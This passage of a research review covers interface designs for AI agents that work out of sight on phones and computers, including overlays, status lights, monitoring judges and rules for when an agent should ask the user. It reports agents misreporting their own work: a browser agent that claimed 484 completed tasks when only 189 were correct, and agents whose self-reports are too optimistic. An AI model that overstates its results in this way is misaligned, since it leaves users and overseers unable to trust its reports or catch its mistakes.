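If the overlay leaves out a detail at the payment step, she could lose the whole order. For example, if the app has kept an old address, an overlay that shows only "£62.40" and the "Pay" button would look fine, and she would send her groceries to the wrong house. A generated card would prevent this only if the model included the address. She could find the address on the full checkout page, though she might have to scroll.

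The whole screen also lets her do things the agent hasn't planned for, if the overlay responds to touch. She might notice at the checkout that a later delivery slot is cheaper and switch to it herself. With a generated card, she can only press the buttons the model has provided, or type a new instruction and wait.

### How a hidden app reaches the screen

All this requires an app that can run unseen and still be available to show. On Android, a virtual display makes this possible in roughly five steps:

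1. The agent's software asks Android for a new display of a certain width, height and pixel density. It supplies an area of memory, called a surface, to hold the picture.
2. The software starts the supermarket's app on this display. The app draws its pages as it would on a phone's own screen, but the picture goes into memory.
3. The agent uses this picture as its screenshot and sends its taps to the virtual display. The woman's taps go to the physical screen, so the two don't collide.
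4. When she needs to see the app, the software copies the picture, or a piece of it, into an overlay above her messages. Alternatively, it moves the app itself to the physical screen.
5. When she has finished, the software removes the overlay or sends the app back. The app has been running all along, so the basket is as she left it.

If the overlay only shows a copy of the hidden app's screen, the software also has to pass the user's taps to the app. For example, if the overlay shows the app at half size, a tap 100 pixels from the overlay's left edge has to land 200 pixels from the left edge of the virtual display. A generated card doesn't need the copy, but each of its buttons has to trigger the right action in the app.

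*AOHP* builds virtual displays into a modified version of Android so that an agent can run several jobs at once. It also intercepts the small messages that Android apps often show for only a few seconds, and keeps them for the agent. Otherwise, if the supermarket's app showed "Out of stock" between two of the agent's screenshots, the agent would miss it, and so would the user, because the app is hidden.

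The AOHP team tested an agent called OpenClaw on 30 tasks. It fully completed 20 on the modified system and 13 on standard Android. The 11 tasks it completed on both took a total of 18.9 minutes on the modified system and 33.9 on standard Android. These figures don't show how much the virtual displays contributed, because AOHP also gave the agent simplified descriptions of each screen, shortcuts for handling files and other aids. The tests also didn't involve any users. Running apps in the background uses a phone's limited memory and can heat it up, and AOHP doesn't yet have a way to share the phone's resources between the agent's hidden apps and whatever the user is doing.

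### What 21 people preferred

The AgentLens team then ran a controlled study with 21 participants, 18 of whom (85.7%) preferred AgentLens. It also had the best usability score of the designs in the study, averaging 1.94 on the Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire (PSSUQ), which is scored from 1 to 7, with lower scores being better. Participants' intention to adopt AgentLens averaged 6.43 out of 7, also the best result.

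The preference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each person had chosen between two designs by tossing a coin, fewer than one in a thousand such studies would have had 18 or more people pick AgentLens. But 21 people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of phone users, which people in such studies rarely are, the share of all users who prefer AgentLens could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%.

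The abstract doesn't name the designs that AgentLens was compared with, so the preference for it is hard to interpret. If those designs were pure foreground and pure background execution, the two extremes that the paper criticises, the result supports mixing the two. But it wouldn't show that switching between three kinds of overlay is worth the added complexity. Participants might have been just as happy with an agent that always showed the whole screen when it needed them. Testing this would require comparing AgentLens with a hybrid that used only one kind of overlay.

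A short study also can't show how people would feel after months of use. Someone who has approved 50 grocery orders may find the overlay tedious, or press "Pay" without reading it. Participants can often guess which design is the researchers' own and may rate it generously. People can also like a display that tells them little, as Buell and Norton found with their travel site.

Most importantly for transparency, the abstract reports no measure of whether participants caught the agent's mistakes. People may have preferred AgentLens but missed errors they would have seen in the foreground. A study could test this by having the agent put the wrong carton in the basket and counting how many people corrected it with each design. Without such a test, the results are good evidence that people find just-in-time overlays pleasant to use, but no evidence that people supervise the agent better with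 them.

### When the generated view is wrong

A generated card can be wrong even when the app is right, because it shows a model's interpretation, whereas the whole screen and the partial view show what the app has drawn. For example, a card based on the mistaken latte report in the study by Liang and colleagues would have asked the customer to approve a large latte, and she would have pressed "Yes" and got a medium.

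Jin and colleagues also warn that a control can look the same after its effect has changed. For example, a "Confirm" button that accepted a carton of milk a minute ago might now pay for the whole order. They recommend that controls keep their meaning and position from one visit to the next. If an action is no longer possible, the interface should make this clear instead of reusing the button for something else. The interface should also show when the agent can't tell what state the app is in.

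One safeguard is to let users check a generated summary against the app. *DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that looks up information in several apps and writes a report. The key points in the report link to screenshots of their source pages, with the relevant part highlighted. The team had 16 people extract information from screenshots for 13 tasks, such as comparing phone prices in two shops, and gave the agent the same screenshots. The agent's reports covered more of the required points than the people's notes did and were about as accurate, although the agent made mistakes in arithmetic and in long lists.

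So a generated summary can be as good as the notes people would have taken themselves. But in a later study with 13 other people, only six preferred to read the report first and keep the original screens as a backup. The others wanted direct access to the originals, and one said that summaries by language models "are not always reliable". The links help only people who open them, and someone busy writing a message may well not do so.

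Another safeguard is to add to the app's own page instead of replacing it. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents DOMSteer, a browser extension that draws help onto a live web page when the user asks for it. DOMSteer edits the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements in which a browser holds each page. It can insert an element, such as a note beside a button. It can also change one, for example by relabelling a "+" button "Add Filter", or rearrange several, for example by moving a chart's legend next to the chart. It never removes anything from the page, and it marks its changes so that the user can undo them. In the grocery order, a tool like this could highlight the new carton in the real basket and add a note that the usual brand is sold out, while leaving the supermarket's own price and buttons in place.

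Hao and colleagues tested DOMSteer with 12 people on two complicated websites, one for exploring data and one for experimenting with neural networks. Each person used DOMSteer on one site and the chat panel of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, on the other. With DOMSteer, they took 25% less time and got everything right, compared with 91.7% with the chat panel. Each person did four tasks per site, so the difference is four wrong answers in 48. The study supports putting help on the page, where the user needs it, but it doesn't show that people would notice more of an agent's mistakes that way, because the participants did the tasks themselves with both tools.

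Additions to a real page can also mislead users. Hao and colleagues tried the method on 101 difficulties that people had run into on the two sites, and nearly all of the generated scripts ran without an error. But a script that runs without an error can still attach a false explanation to the right button. Users might trust such a note more than a separate card because it looks like part of the site.

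Generating an interface also takes time. In early tests by Hao and colleagues, a large model took between 4 and 20 seconds to produce each piece of help. So they had a model write 120 pieces in advance for each site, and DOMSteer picks the closest match. Generating help from scratch took 11.8 times as long on average and scored only slightly higher. GPT-5.4 rated it 8.96 out of 10 for resolving the user's difficulty, compared with 8.38 for the prepared help.

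A shopping agent could use the same approach. Substitutions and payments come up in almost every order, so a designer could prepare a card for each and have the software copy the product names, prices and address directly from the app. The card would appear sooner, and the model would have fewer chances to get a number wrong. Prepared cards would be less useful for problems the designer had not foreseen.

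To protect privacy, AOHP replaces details such as a home address or payment card number with placeholders before the agent sees them, and a trusted part of the operating system fills in the real values when they are needed. This worked as intended in tests on a payment app that the team built for them. But an agent that sees only a placeholder can't notice that an address is old or write the address on a card for the user to check. The operating system would have to draw that part of the card itself.

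### When the user wants to look

A just-in-time overlay appears when the agent has a reason to show it. Jin and colleagues point out that AgentLens does not specify how a user can return to the task between those moments to check on it or change something herself. Their own solution is a small marker at the edge of the screen that she can open at any time.

An agent can't draw attention to a mistake it hasn't detected. If it adds four croissants to the basket but registers only one, it has no reason to show the basket. It may also register an action correctly but not classify it as important. AOHP, for example, lets an agent search for products freely but requires explicit confirmation before a purchase. Putting a different oat milk in the basket costs nothing and is easy to undo, so a rule that covered only purchases would show the woman the payment but not the substitution. Any rule for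 when to show the overlay will miss some cases like this.

DroidRetriever gives some idea of how often users want to step in at a moment the agent hasn't chosen. It works in the foreground. Before each tap, a purple rectangle flashes three times over the target and a caption names it. A dashboard lists the parts of the task, ticks them off as the agent completes them, and maps the screens the agent has visited. A floating button lets the user take over at any time. When the agent reaches a screen that involves a payment or personal information, it pauses on its own and the phone vibrates.

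In a study with 22 participants and 22 tasks, people took over on their own initiative in 33.1% of tasks. Bian and colleagues sorted these interventions by cause:

| Why the user stepped in | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| To correct an error, such as a mishandled pop-up | 62.5% |
| Out of distrust, when the agent could have recovered by itself | 12.5% |
| To stop unnecessary work, when the user already had what they wanted | 10.4% |
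| Other reasons, such as a network failure or a test to prove that the user is human | 14.6% |

An overlay controlled by the agent would probably have missed most of these. An agent can report that the network is down or that a website requires proof that the user is human, but it is much less likely to report an error it is making, and it can't detect that the user is already satisfied.

The rate may not carry over to today's agents. DroidRetriever ran on Qwen-2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and without help it reached the right screens in only 17 of the 22 tasks. With a better agent, people would have fewer errors to correct. Participants also knew they could intervene to improve the report, so they may have watched more closely than people do at home. The agent only looked things up, and an error in a purchase would do more harm. Bian and colleagues don't say how many errors participants missed,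 so this study, too, doesn't show how well people catch mistakes.

In tasks where people intervened, they did so 1.8 times on average, and most needed only a few taps to correct the agent. On tasks involving several apps, participants rated their mental effort at 1.2 out of 5 with DroidRetriever and 4.4 by hand. However, they didn't finish significantly sooner with the agent, and it occupied the phone while it worked.

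In the later study, 12 of the 13 participants named the view of the agent's progress and the ability to take over as the most valuable features. Most preferred to take over by touching the phone, because they didn't have to put the problem into words. One compared it to freeing a robot vacuum cleaner from a corner. This supports keeping the whole app within reach, even if the agent normally shows only a card.

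A virtual display would let the user look at the hidden app without tying up the phone. The app's image stays in memory, so a button could bring it forward at any time, but the user would still have to know when to press it. In the grocery order, the woman would catch the wrong carton only if she happened to open the basket after the substitution, or if the overlay at the checkout listed what had changed since last week.

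## Can small status signals replace watching the agent?

An agent working out of sight could keep one small signal in view, such as a coloured dot or a line of text, so the user knows when to look. A signal that stays at the edge of attention and can be read at a glance is called an ambient display. In the grocery order, the woman would keep writing her messages while the signal was green and open the supermarket's app only when it changed. This works only if the signal changes when something goes wrong and she notices the change.

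The idea goes back to Weiser and Brown (1995) at Xerox PARC, who called it calm technology. Calm technology moves information between the centre of a person's attention and the "periphery", which they define as whatever the person is attuned to without explicitly attending to it. A driver, for example, usually ignores the noise of the engine but notices immediately if it sounds odd. Their main example is an eight-foot plastic string that the artist Natalie Jeremijenko hung from a small motor in an office ceiling. Data passing through a nearby network cable made the motor twitch, so the string whirled when the network was busy and barely moved when it was quiet.

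Weiser and Brown thought screens were less suited to this, because people have to interpret the symbols on them. *Comparing awareness and distraction between desktop and peripheral-vision displays* reports an experiment that fits their view. People kept track of a simulated workgroup during a visually demanding task. They learned more from a display in their peripheral vision than from one on the desktop, and glanced at it less than half as often. An agent's status is also harder to convey than network traffic, because the woman has to know whether to put her messages aside, whereas nobody has to act on a whirling string.

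### How Sidekick chooses a colour

The most thoroughly tested ambient display for a computer-use agent is Sidekick, which Chang and colleagues designed after surveying users of AI tools. Sidekick doesn't operate the computer. It monitors an agent that does, in four steps:

1. Sidekick captures the screen before and after each of the agent's actions.
2. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the two screenshots and judges whether the new screen matches the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. If nothing has changed, or the wrong thing has, Sidekick counts the action as an error.
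3. Sidekick keeps count of consecutive errors and shows the result as the colour of a small window that stays on top of the user's other windows. The window is green at first. It turns yellow when the count exceeds three, orange when it exceeds six and red when it exceeds eight.
4. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent so that the user can step in.

The window also contains a small picture of the agent's screen and a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing.

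A second model is useful here because agents' own reports are often too optimistic, as *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) notes.

In the grocery order, the agent takes a step every nine seconds. If it got stuck, the window would turn yellow after 36 seconds and red after 81, so the woman could tell a stuck agent from a slow one.

The window would probably stay green when the agent adds another brand of oat milk to the basket, because the screen would match the agent's subgoal. The second model might instead compare the screen with the woman's original request and count an error, but a single error doesn't change the colour, and the next successful step would presumably reset the count. The payment wouldn't change the colour either, because nothing has failed. The colour shows only whether the agent is making progress, so it can stay green while the agent does something she would object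 to.

The written summary could mention the new brand, but the next summary would replace it a few seconds later. Plaue and Stasko's *Animation in a Peripheral Display* describes peripheral displays as "not suitable for mission critical matters". Paying for the groceries is probably mission critical for the woman, so she would need a confirmation request whatever the colour of the window.

### When the user comes back

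When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick pauses it and summarises what it has done, including any errors. The user can read the summary or listen to it with screenshots that appear in time with the narration. Afterwards, Sidekick marks the agent's actions on the screen, for example in green for earlier ones and blue for recent ones. This could confuse people, because green means "going well" in the small window.

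If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads the agent's messages aloud and annotates the screen as it speaks. In a photo editor example, a box appears around a cat at the word "cat", and a marker shows the agent's click at the word "click". Keyboard commands appear as text, and clicks and typing have sound effects.

### Sums in front, a spreadsheet behind

Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick with 30 people aged 18 to 32, recruited through posts at their university. Participants imagined they were teaching assistants with an arithmetic assignment due and a set of scores to enter. Their main task was to solve problems such as two-digit additions in a browser, and their second was to copy scores from a reference table into three spreadsheet columns of 16 cells each. In most sessions, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the copying. The researchers had it fill each column and then introduce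 two random errors.

Participants earned one point for a correct sum and lost one for a wrong sum. They earned three points for a correct cell, lost 12 for a wrong cell, and scored nothing for a blank. In pilot studies, people overlooked the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided using the agent when it was larger.

The experiment had four conditions:

- **Manual:** the participant did both tasks without an agent.
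- **Chat:** the agent worked behind the browser, and its messages appeared in a chat window there.
- **Peripheral text:** the participant had the chat window and also a small window in front, which summarised the agent's state in words and never changed colour.
- **Sidekick:** the participant had the chat window and all of Sidekick's features.

Each person did eight sessions of eight minutes. The first and last were manual, and in between they used each of the three agent displays twice, in an order that varied between people.

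The table gives the averages per session. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

| Measure | Manual | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.4 | 138.6 | 162.4 | Higher than manual: chat (p = 0.007) and Sidekick (p < 0.001), but not peripheral text (p = 0.075). Sidekick higher than peripheral text (p = 0.001), but not chat (p = 0.079) |
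| Spreadsheet score | – | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 | Sidekick higher than chat (p = 0.006) and peripheral text (p < 0.001) |
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 | Sidekick lower than chat (p < 0.001) and peripheral text (p = 0.004); no significant difference between those two |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 | No significant differences (p = 0.080) |
| Seconds of monitoring per switch | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 | No significant differences (p = 0.278) |
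| Perceived workload | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 | All three agent conditions lower than manual; no significant differences among them |

Sidekick's clearest benefit is that people left about half as many errors in the spreadsheet as with chat, a difference of 1.2 errors. Correcting a wrong cell was worth 15 points, because it removed a 12-point penalty and earned three points. Fewer errors therefore account for 18 points of Sidekick's 19.5-point lead over chat on the spreadsheet.

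Sidekick's advantage over chat in total score was smaller, about 14 points, and only marginally significant, because people earned fewer points on the sums with Sidekick. Subtracting the spreadsheet scores from the totals gives about 64 points on the sums with Sidekick, 69 with chat and 70 with peripheral text. These differences were not significant (p = 0.222) and could be due to chance, but Sidekick may have taken a little attention away from the main task.

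Sidekick didn't replace watching the agent. People switched tasks about 12 times in eight minutes, almost as often as with chat. The visits seem to have been shorter, but neither difference was significant. One participant said that "monitoring becomes an extra task". Sidekick seems to have helped people find more of the errors with about the same amount of checking.

Participants rated Sidekick's feedback as more helpful for multitasking than chat (p = 0.005) or peripheral text (p = 0.020). They also felt better able to notice errors in time with Sidekick (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Their trust in the system and their confidence that they had done both tasks accurately did not differ significantly between the three displays. This would be expected if trust was calibrated, since all three displays reported on the same unreliable agent.

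### Why text at the edge of the screen didn't help

Peripheral text puts a short summary where the user can see it without changing windows, which seems close to what an ambient display should do. People who had it still left about as many errors in the spreadsheet as people who had only the chat window.

A colour change is easier to notice than text during arithmetic, partly because reading also takes concentration. One participant found it "impossible to do the calculation and see the text at the same time". Another said that, without colour changes, it took extra time to read the text and work out whether something was wrong.

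The unchanging colour also gave people false reassurance. One participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". The chat condition had no such signal, so people had to look at the agent's work to find out how it was going. With peripheral text, they could take the small window's unchanging colour as a sign that they didn't need to look.

People with peripheral text scored ten points lower on the spreadsheet than people with chat, even though they left slightly fewer errors. By the scoring rules, they must have had about four fewer correct cells and more blanks. The agent may have sometimes stalled without people noticing, but Chang and colleagues do not report the number of blanks, and the difference may be due to chance.

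Some people had the opposite problem with Sidekick. The participant who complained of split attention preferred the chat window for its simplicity and asked for "a simple, on-demand color cue". But the same person said the colours were quicker to understand than the chat log, so they were presumably objecting to everything else about Sidekick. Others suggested brief sounds instead of visual changes, or found the speech unnecessary when they were already watching the agent.

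### Which part of Sidekick worked?

The experiment can't show which of Sidekick's features made the difference, because participants had them all together. Compared with peripheral text, Sidekick added changing colours, a picture of the agent's screen, replays, speech, annotations and an automatic pause. In interviews, 21 of the 30 participants credited the colours, 19 the written summaries, 13 the marks on recent actions and 12 the pictures. However, the peripheral text condition also had written summaries, and people did no better with it than with chat.

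The colours may not have flagged the planted errors. The window turns yellow only after four consecutive errors, and the agent planted two per column. Entering a wrong score can take several actions, such as clicking a cell, typing and pressing Enter, so two wrong scores might have been enough to turn it yellow. But if the second model compared the screen with the agent's subgoal, which was then to enter a wrong score, it would have found no error. People may instead have found the errors in the replay or by looking at the recently changed cells. Chang and colleagues don't say how often the window changed colour or how often the second model was right. Testing the colours without the replay or the annotations would help to settle this.

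The tasks were also artificial. Participants could easily spot a wrong cell by comparing it with a table, but only the woman knows whether she would accept another brand of oat milk. Participants knew that errors were likely and costly, so they had good reason to stay alert for eight minutes at a time. People who have used a reliable agent for months may not have that reason. The participants were young, many studied computing, and they worked on a laptop, which has more room than a phone for an extra window.

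### How often would the colour be right?

Later work on automatic judges gives some idea of how far to trust a colour chosen by a model. Judging a single step seems fairly easy. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-Plus and two people judged whether agents had reached 518 intermediate checkpoints. The model's agreement with the people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements arose because the relevant part of the screen was hidden, for example behind another window.

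Judging whether a whole task went as the user asked is harder. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair produced runs that looked competent but didn't fulfil the request. In one example, the instruction called for a triangle in a logo, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly.

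On the 528 hardest cases, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for looking through the screenshots, rejected 90.0% of the bad runs but accepted only 71.8% of the good ones. As a status light, it would have shown red for more than a quarter of the tasks that had gone well, and users might have learned to ignore it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model cheap enough to run all the time, did little better than guessing. Lù and colleagues had picked these cases because other models got them wrong. On the easier ones, GPT-5.5 was right about 93% of the time, with good and bad runs weighted equally. OpenAI has since released better models.

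A judge that sees only the screen will miss some failures, however good it is. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* gives the example of an agent that types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before the file is saved. Every screenshot looks right, so Sidekick's window would presumably stay green. The paper's system adds a judge that can open files and query databases to check the result. On a phone, the equivalent would be to check the order confirmation to see what the supermarket will deliver.

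### Can people read the signal?

A correct signal is useless if the user doesn't know what it means. *The Signal Rail* (Grella, 2026) cites a study in which 1,006 smart speaker users correctly identified only about 37% of the light signals tested. In another study it cites, a single light blinked in patterns designed for eleven states, but people could tell only five categories apart. By contrast, participants in the Sidekick experiment had only four colours to learn and practised beforehand.

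Colour alone also doesn't work for people who can't distinguish red from green. For agents that run in a terminal window, Grella proposes a one-line strip that uses movement and shape as well as colour. Marks advance to the right while the agent acts and freeze while it waits. An error breaks the strip into fragments, and when the agent needs an answer, two markers alternate on the side that represents the user. A word such as "WAITING" always appears beside the strip. The strip stays still when nothing is happening, so that movement remains meaningful. Plaue and Stasko cite similar advice from earlier research to use little animation and especially to avoid continuous animation.

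Grella also lets the strip show a percentage only if the software reports one. Otherwise, the strip just shows that work is going on. He hypothesizes that faking progress teaches users to distrust an interface's other signals. *Project Progress Desk* (2026), a demonstration for people who run many coding agents, applies a similar rule. Its progress bars move only after an agent submits a short report of a result and the system checks it against the project's task list. For example, a report that 23 of 30 test runs are complete raises one project from 58.4% to 64.4%.

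In the grocery order, "18 of 24 items in basket" would pass this test because the software can count the items, but "75% done" would fail because finding a delivery slot might take longer than everything else. Nobody has tested whether users can read Grella's strip, and he acknowledges that people who rely on a screen reader can't use it.

### Signals from several agents

Status signals may be more useful to people who run several agents, because nobody can watch them all. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers rarely watched an agent in real time and instead relied on quick glances or a review of the finished work.

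In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard that shows each coding agent's task as a card. The card is blue while the agent works and green when the agent reports that it is done. If the agent needs attention, the card blinks yellow and shows the agent's question. To answer, the developer clicks through to the agent's own window. In their earlier interviews with 14 developers, errors and requests for clarification were the events people most consistently missed.

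Sixteen developers then spent up to 20 minutes on a set of six programming tasks with ParallelPilot and up to 20 minutes on another set without it. With it, they completed 0.445 tasks a minute on average, 63% more than the 0.272 they completed without it (p = 0.003). They also ran about one more agent at their busiest moment and reported that keeping track took less effort. Fourteen of the 16 preferred ParallelPilot to their current set-up.

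But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone off course. A developer can see from a yellow card that an agent needs help, but she still has to understand its work before she can correct it. Long and colleagues suggest giving developers an easy way to get from the overview to the code.

Like the Sidekick study, this one tested several features together. ParallelPilot also plans which tasks can run at the same time and keeps a log of each agent's work, and the planning alone could have saved a lot of time. Participants didn't have to review the agents' code, so the speed-up was measured without much of the checking that real work would require.

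### Leaving a task and coming back to it

Sidekick and ParallelPilot mainly tell the user when an agent is in trouble. *Calm Agent*, the position paper by Jin and colleagues, is more concerned with making it easy to leave a task and return to it. They describe tasks that run for minutes or hours while the user gives them a few seconds at a time, and they distinguish three things she might do in those seconds:

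- **Delegate:** she states a goal in words, or changes it. In the grocery order, she might add, "Nothing over £5."
- **Adjust:** she uses a control that is already there, such as a button that pauses the order.
- **Check:** she reads the current status without giving an instruction.

Delegating, adjusting and checking all use one persistent record of the task. It holds the goal, the constraints, the observed state of the task, the actions available to the user and a history of events. Delegating changes the goal or the constraints, adjusting triggers one of the actions, and checking reads the state. The agent keeps updating the state and the history while the user is away, so she doesn't have to reconstruct them from a conversation when she returns. If the agent recorded the oat milk substitution in the history, the woman could find it there even if no signal had alerted her.

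The team's prototype, Orvlet, runs on a desktop computer and operates websites in a separate browser in the background. Each task appears at the edge of the screen as a small pill-shaped label with its name, its status and one main control. If the user doesn't interact with the pills for three seconds and no task needs her attention, they fade to partly transparent. They become solid again when she moves the pointer over them, and each opens into a larger card with more controls.

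If Orvlet needs information from the user, it shows a question at the edge of the screen and leaves it there until she reads or dismisses it. The question doesn't take over the keyboard, so whatever she is typing still goes into her document.

Jin and colleagues report no user evaluation of Orvlet, so there is no evidence yet that people notice its signals or find it easier to return to a task. Their examples are also undemanding. Orvlet plays background music, shows the time in two cities next to a countdown, looks up how many people have starred a software project, and compares two share prices. None of these tasks involves spending money, and a user can hear the music stop without a status signal.

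Fading could mislead users in a task like the grocery order. The pill stays solid only if the system detects something that needs attention, so it would fade after a mistake that the agent hadn't detected. The user might then take the faded pill as a sign that all was well, as some people did with the unchanging window in the Sidekick experiment. A study could measure how often this happens by planting errors in Orvlet's tasks and comparing pills that fade with pills that don't.

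## When should the agent interrupt the user?

An agent that works in the background has to decide at every step whether to carry on or ask the user. Asking too often can take as much of the user's attention as watching the agent would, while asking too rarely leaves the user with mistakes they could have prevented. Researchers have had a rule for this decision since 1999, but using it requires several estimates that are hard to make, including how likely the user is to notice a mistake when the agent asks.

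### Weighing a question against a mistake

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), explained the rule through LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that she wanted to make an appointment or see her calendar. It could then act, by opening the calendar and filling in an appointment, or do nothing. Each choice could turn out to be what she wanted or not, and Horvitz gave each of the four outcomes a value, *u*:

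- Expected value of acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- Expected value of doing nothing = *p* × *u*(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing, unwanted)

The two are equal at one value of *p*. Above this threshold LookOut should act, and below it LookOut should do nothing.

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted an appointment. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but asking before creating a wanted one wastes time. LookOut therefore used two thresholds for *p*. It did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one.

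The grocery agent already has its instructions, so it mostly chooses between proceeding and asking. Suppose a wrong order takes the woman 20 minutes to fix and a question takes her one minute to answer. If *p* is now the chance that the order is wrong, proceeding takes 20*p* minutes of her time on average. The agent should ask when this is more than one minute, which means when *p* is above 5%.

This assumes that she notices every mistake the agent asks about. If she catches only 70% of them, asking costs one minute plus the mistakes she misses, or 1 + 6*p*. The threshold then rises to one in 14, or about 7%. In general, the agent should ask when:

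chance of a mistake > cost of asking ÷ (share of mistakes the user catches × cost of a mistake)

The threshold varies greatly with the costs. The figures below are invented, and each row assumes that she catches 70% of mistakes.

| Situation | Cost of a mistake | Cost of asking | Ask when the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 7% |
| Wrong order, with a confirmation she can read in ten seconds | 20 minutes | 10 seconds | 1.2% |
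| Wrong order, when she is in the middle of a difficult message | 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 21% |
| Wrong oat milk | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 71% |

A confirmation request is worth showing far more often if it is quick to read. Waiting for a break in the user's work also makes a question less disruptive. Similarly, Horvitz had LookOut wait longer before offering help with longer messages, after timing several users and finding that they spent longer on such messages before turning to their calendars.

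The oat milk question can wait, because the woman can easily swap a carton in the basket. The agent could choose a substitute, finish the shopping and ask her about it at the checkout, where it has to interrupt her anyway.

Horvitz does not report testing whether LookOut's thresholds left people better off, but the approach is still in use. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision to intervene as the same kind of trade-off between benefit and burden.

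### Estimating the chance of a mistake

One way to estimate *p* is to have the agent rate its own confidence. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent to score each of its actions from 1 to 5. They ran an existing agent on real phones while a larger model, GPT-4o, chose its own action at each step and scored the agent's action. A score of 5 meant that the action was right. After checking these records, they trained the agent on them to produce an action and a score together. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the agent asks for help.

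In a test of 50 tasks on real phones, the original agent completed 26%. OS-Kairos completed 32% when GPT-4o answered its requests for help, and 70% when a person did. Its requests therefore seem to have come at useful moments, but the benefit depended on who answered. In tests on recorded tasks, more than 70% of its requests came at steps where it needed help, so up to 30% were unnecessary.

Even a low rate of unnecessary questions adds up over a long task. The grocery order has 38 steps that don't matter to the woman. If the agent asked about 5% of them, she would get about two unnecessary questions per order, as many as the useful ones.

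The scores also aren't probabilities, so before applying a 7% threshold, a designer would have to count how often actions with each score turn out to be wrong. OS-Kairos uses one threshold for every action, so a score of 4 leads to the same decision whether the agent is about to scroll or make a payment. By Horvitz's rule, the agent should need much more confidence to pay than to scroll.

A low score doesn't tell the user what the problem is, either. In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) criticise OS-Kairos for this. Their own agent asks a specific question, then uses the answer to continue by itself. They trained it to recognise four situations in which to ask, and tested it on screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. The percentages below show how often an agent chose the right next action. For existing agents, each row gives the best result among the 13 that the team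 tested.

| Situation | In the grocery order | Best existing agent | VeriOS, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several options fit the request | Two other brands of oat milk are in stock | 23.8% | 47.6% |
| Information is missing | She hasn't said when she will be at home | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Something has gone wrong | A pop-up covers the page | 59.1% | 84.1% |
| The action is sensitive | The app wants access to her location | 81.5% | 94.1% |
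| Normal | The search field is ready | 72.0% | 70.1% |

Existing agents often don't recognise when they should ask the user. When Wu and colleagues had existing agents identify the situation in each screenshot, the agents were right 47% to 61% of the time, while VeriOS was right at most 80% of the time.

The test was small. Judging by the percentages, only 14 of the screenshots had information missing and 42 offered several options. When VeriOS asked a question, it received a prewritten answer, so the results don't show how live users would respond. VeriOS also did worst when several options fit, which is the situation the woman faces when her oat milk is sold out.

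### When only the user can choose

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) focus on choices like this one. They first gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week. People who use a screen reader can't glance at the other products on a page while an agent works. A sighted person whose agent works out of sight can't either, so the findings may apply more widely.

The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but it had completed only 189 of them correctly. It had failed at 113. In the other 182, it had not asked the user to clarify an unclear request. Some of these requests lacked a detail, such as a travel date, while others could be met equally well by several options. One participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. In later interviews about a sample of tasks, participants said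 that in 95% of such cases they had not realised there was a choice.

Morae, the agent that the team then built, checks for open choices before each action:

1. It does any groundwork that the choice depends on. For example, it sorts the drinks by price, because it can't tell whether two are equally cheap until it has done so.
2. It writes itself questions, such as whether more than one product fits the request, and answers them from the screen and the record of its actions.
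3. If there is a choice to make, it checks whether it knows enough for the user to decide. If not, it collects more details, such as flavours and ratings.
4. It pauses, plays a tone and shows a short form with the options.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae, an agent that pauses to ask the user questions, on 256 tasks, half of which required a question. Morae paused at the right step in 65.6% of the tasks that required one, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's agent at the time, Operator. Simply instructing a model to pause when the user's preference was unclear worked in only 18.0%. But about four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step, and it completed fewer of the tasks that required no question than Operator did (44.8% against 55.5%).

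In a study with ten other blind or low-vision people, all of them preferred Morae to Operator and to a simpler agent. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 with Operator. They also took longer with Morae, averaging 129 seconds compared with 87. The difference of about 42 seconds is close to the one minute assumed in the grocery example.

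The study can't show how much of the preference was due to the pauses, because Morae also played a sound for each action, while Operator showed a remote browser as images that a screen reader couldn't read. Morae ran on GPT-4o, and current models may be better at detecting when a user has a choice.

### Grading requests by what is at stake

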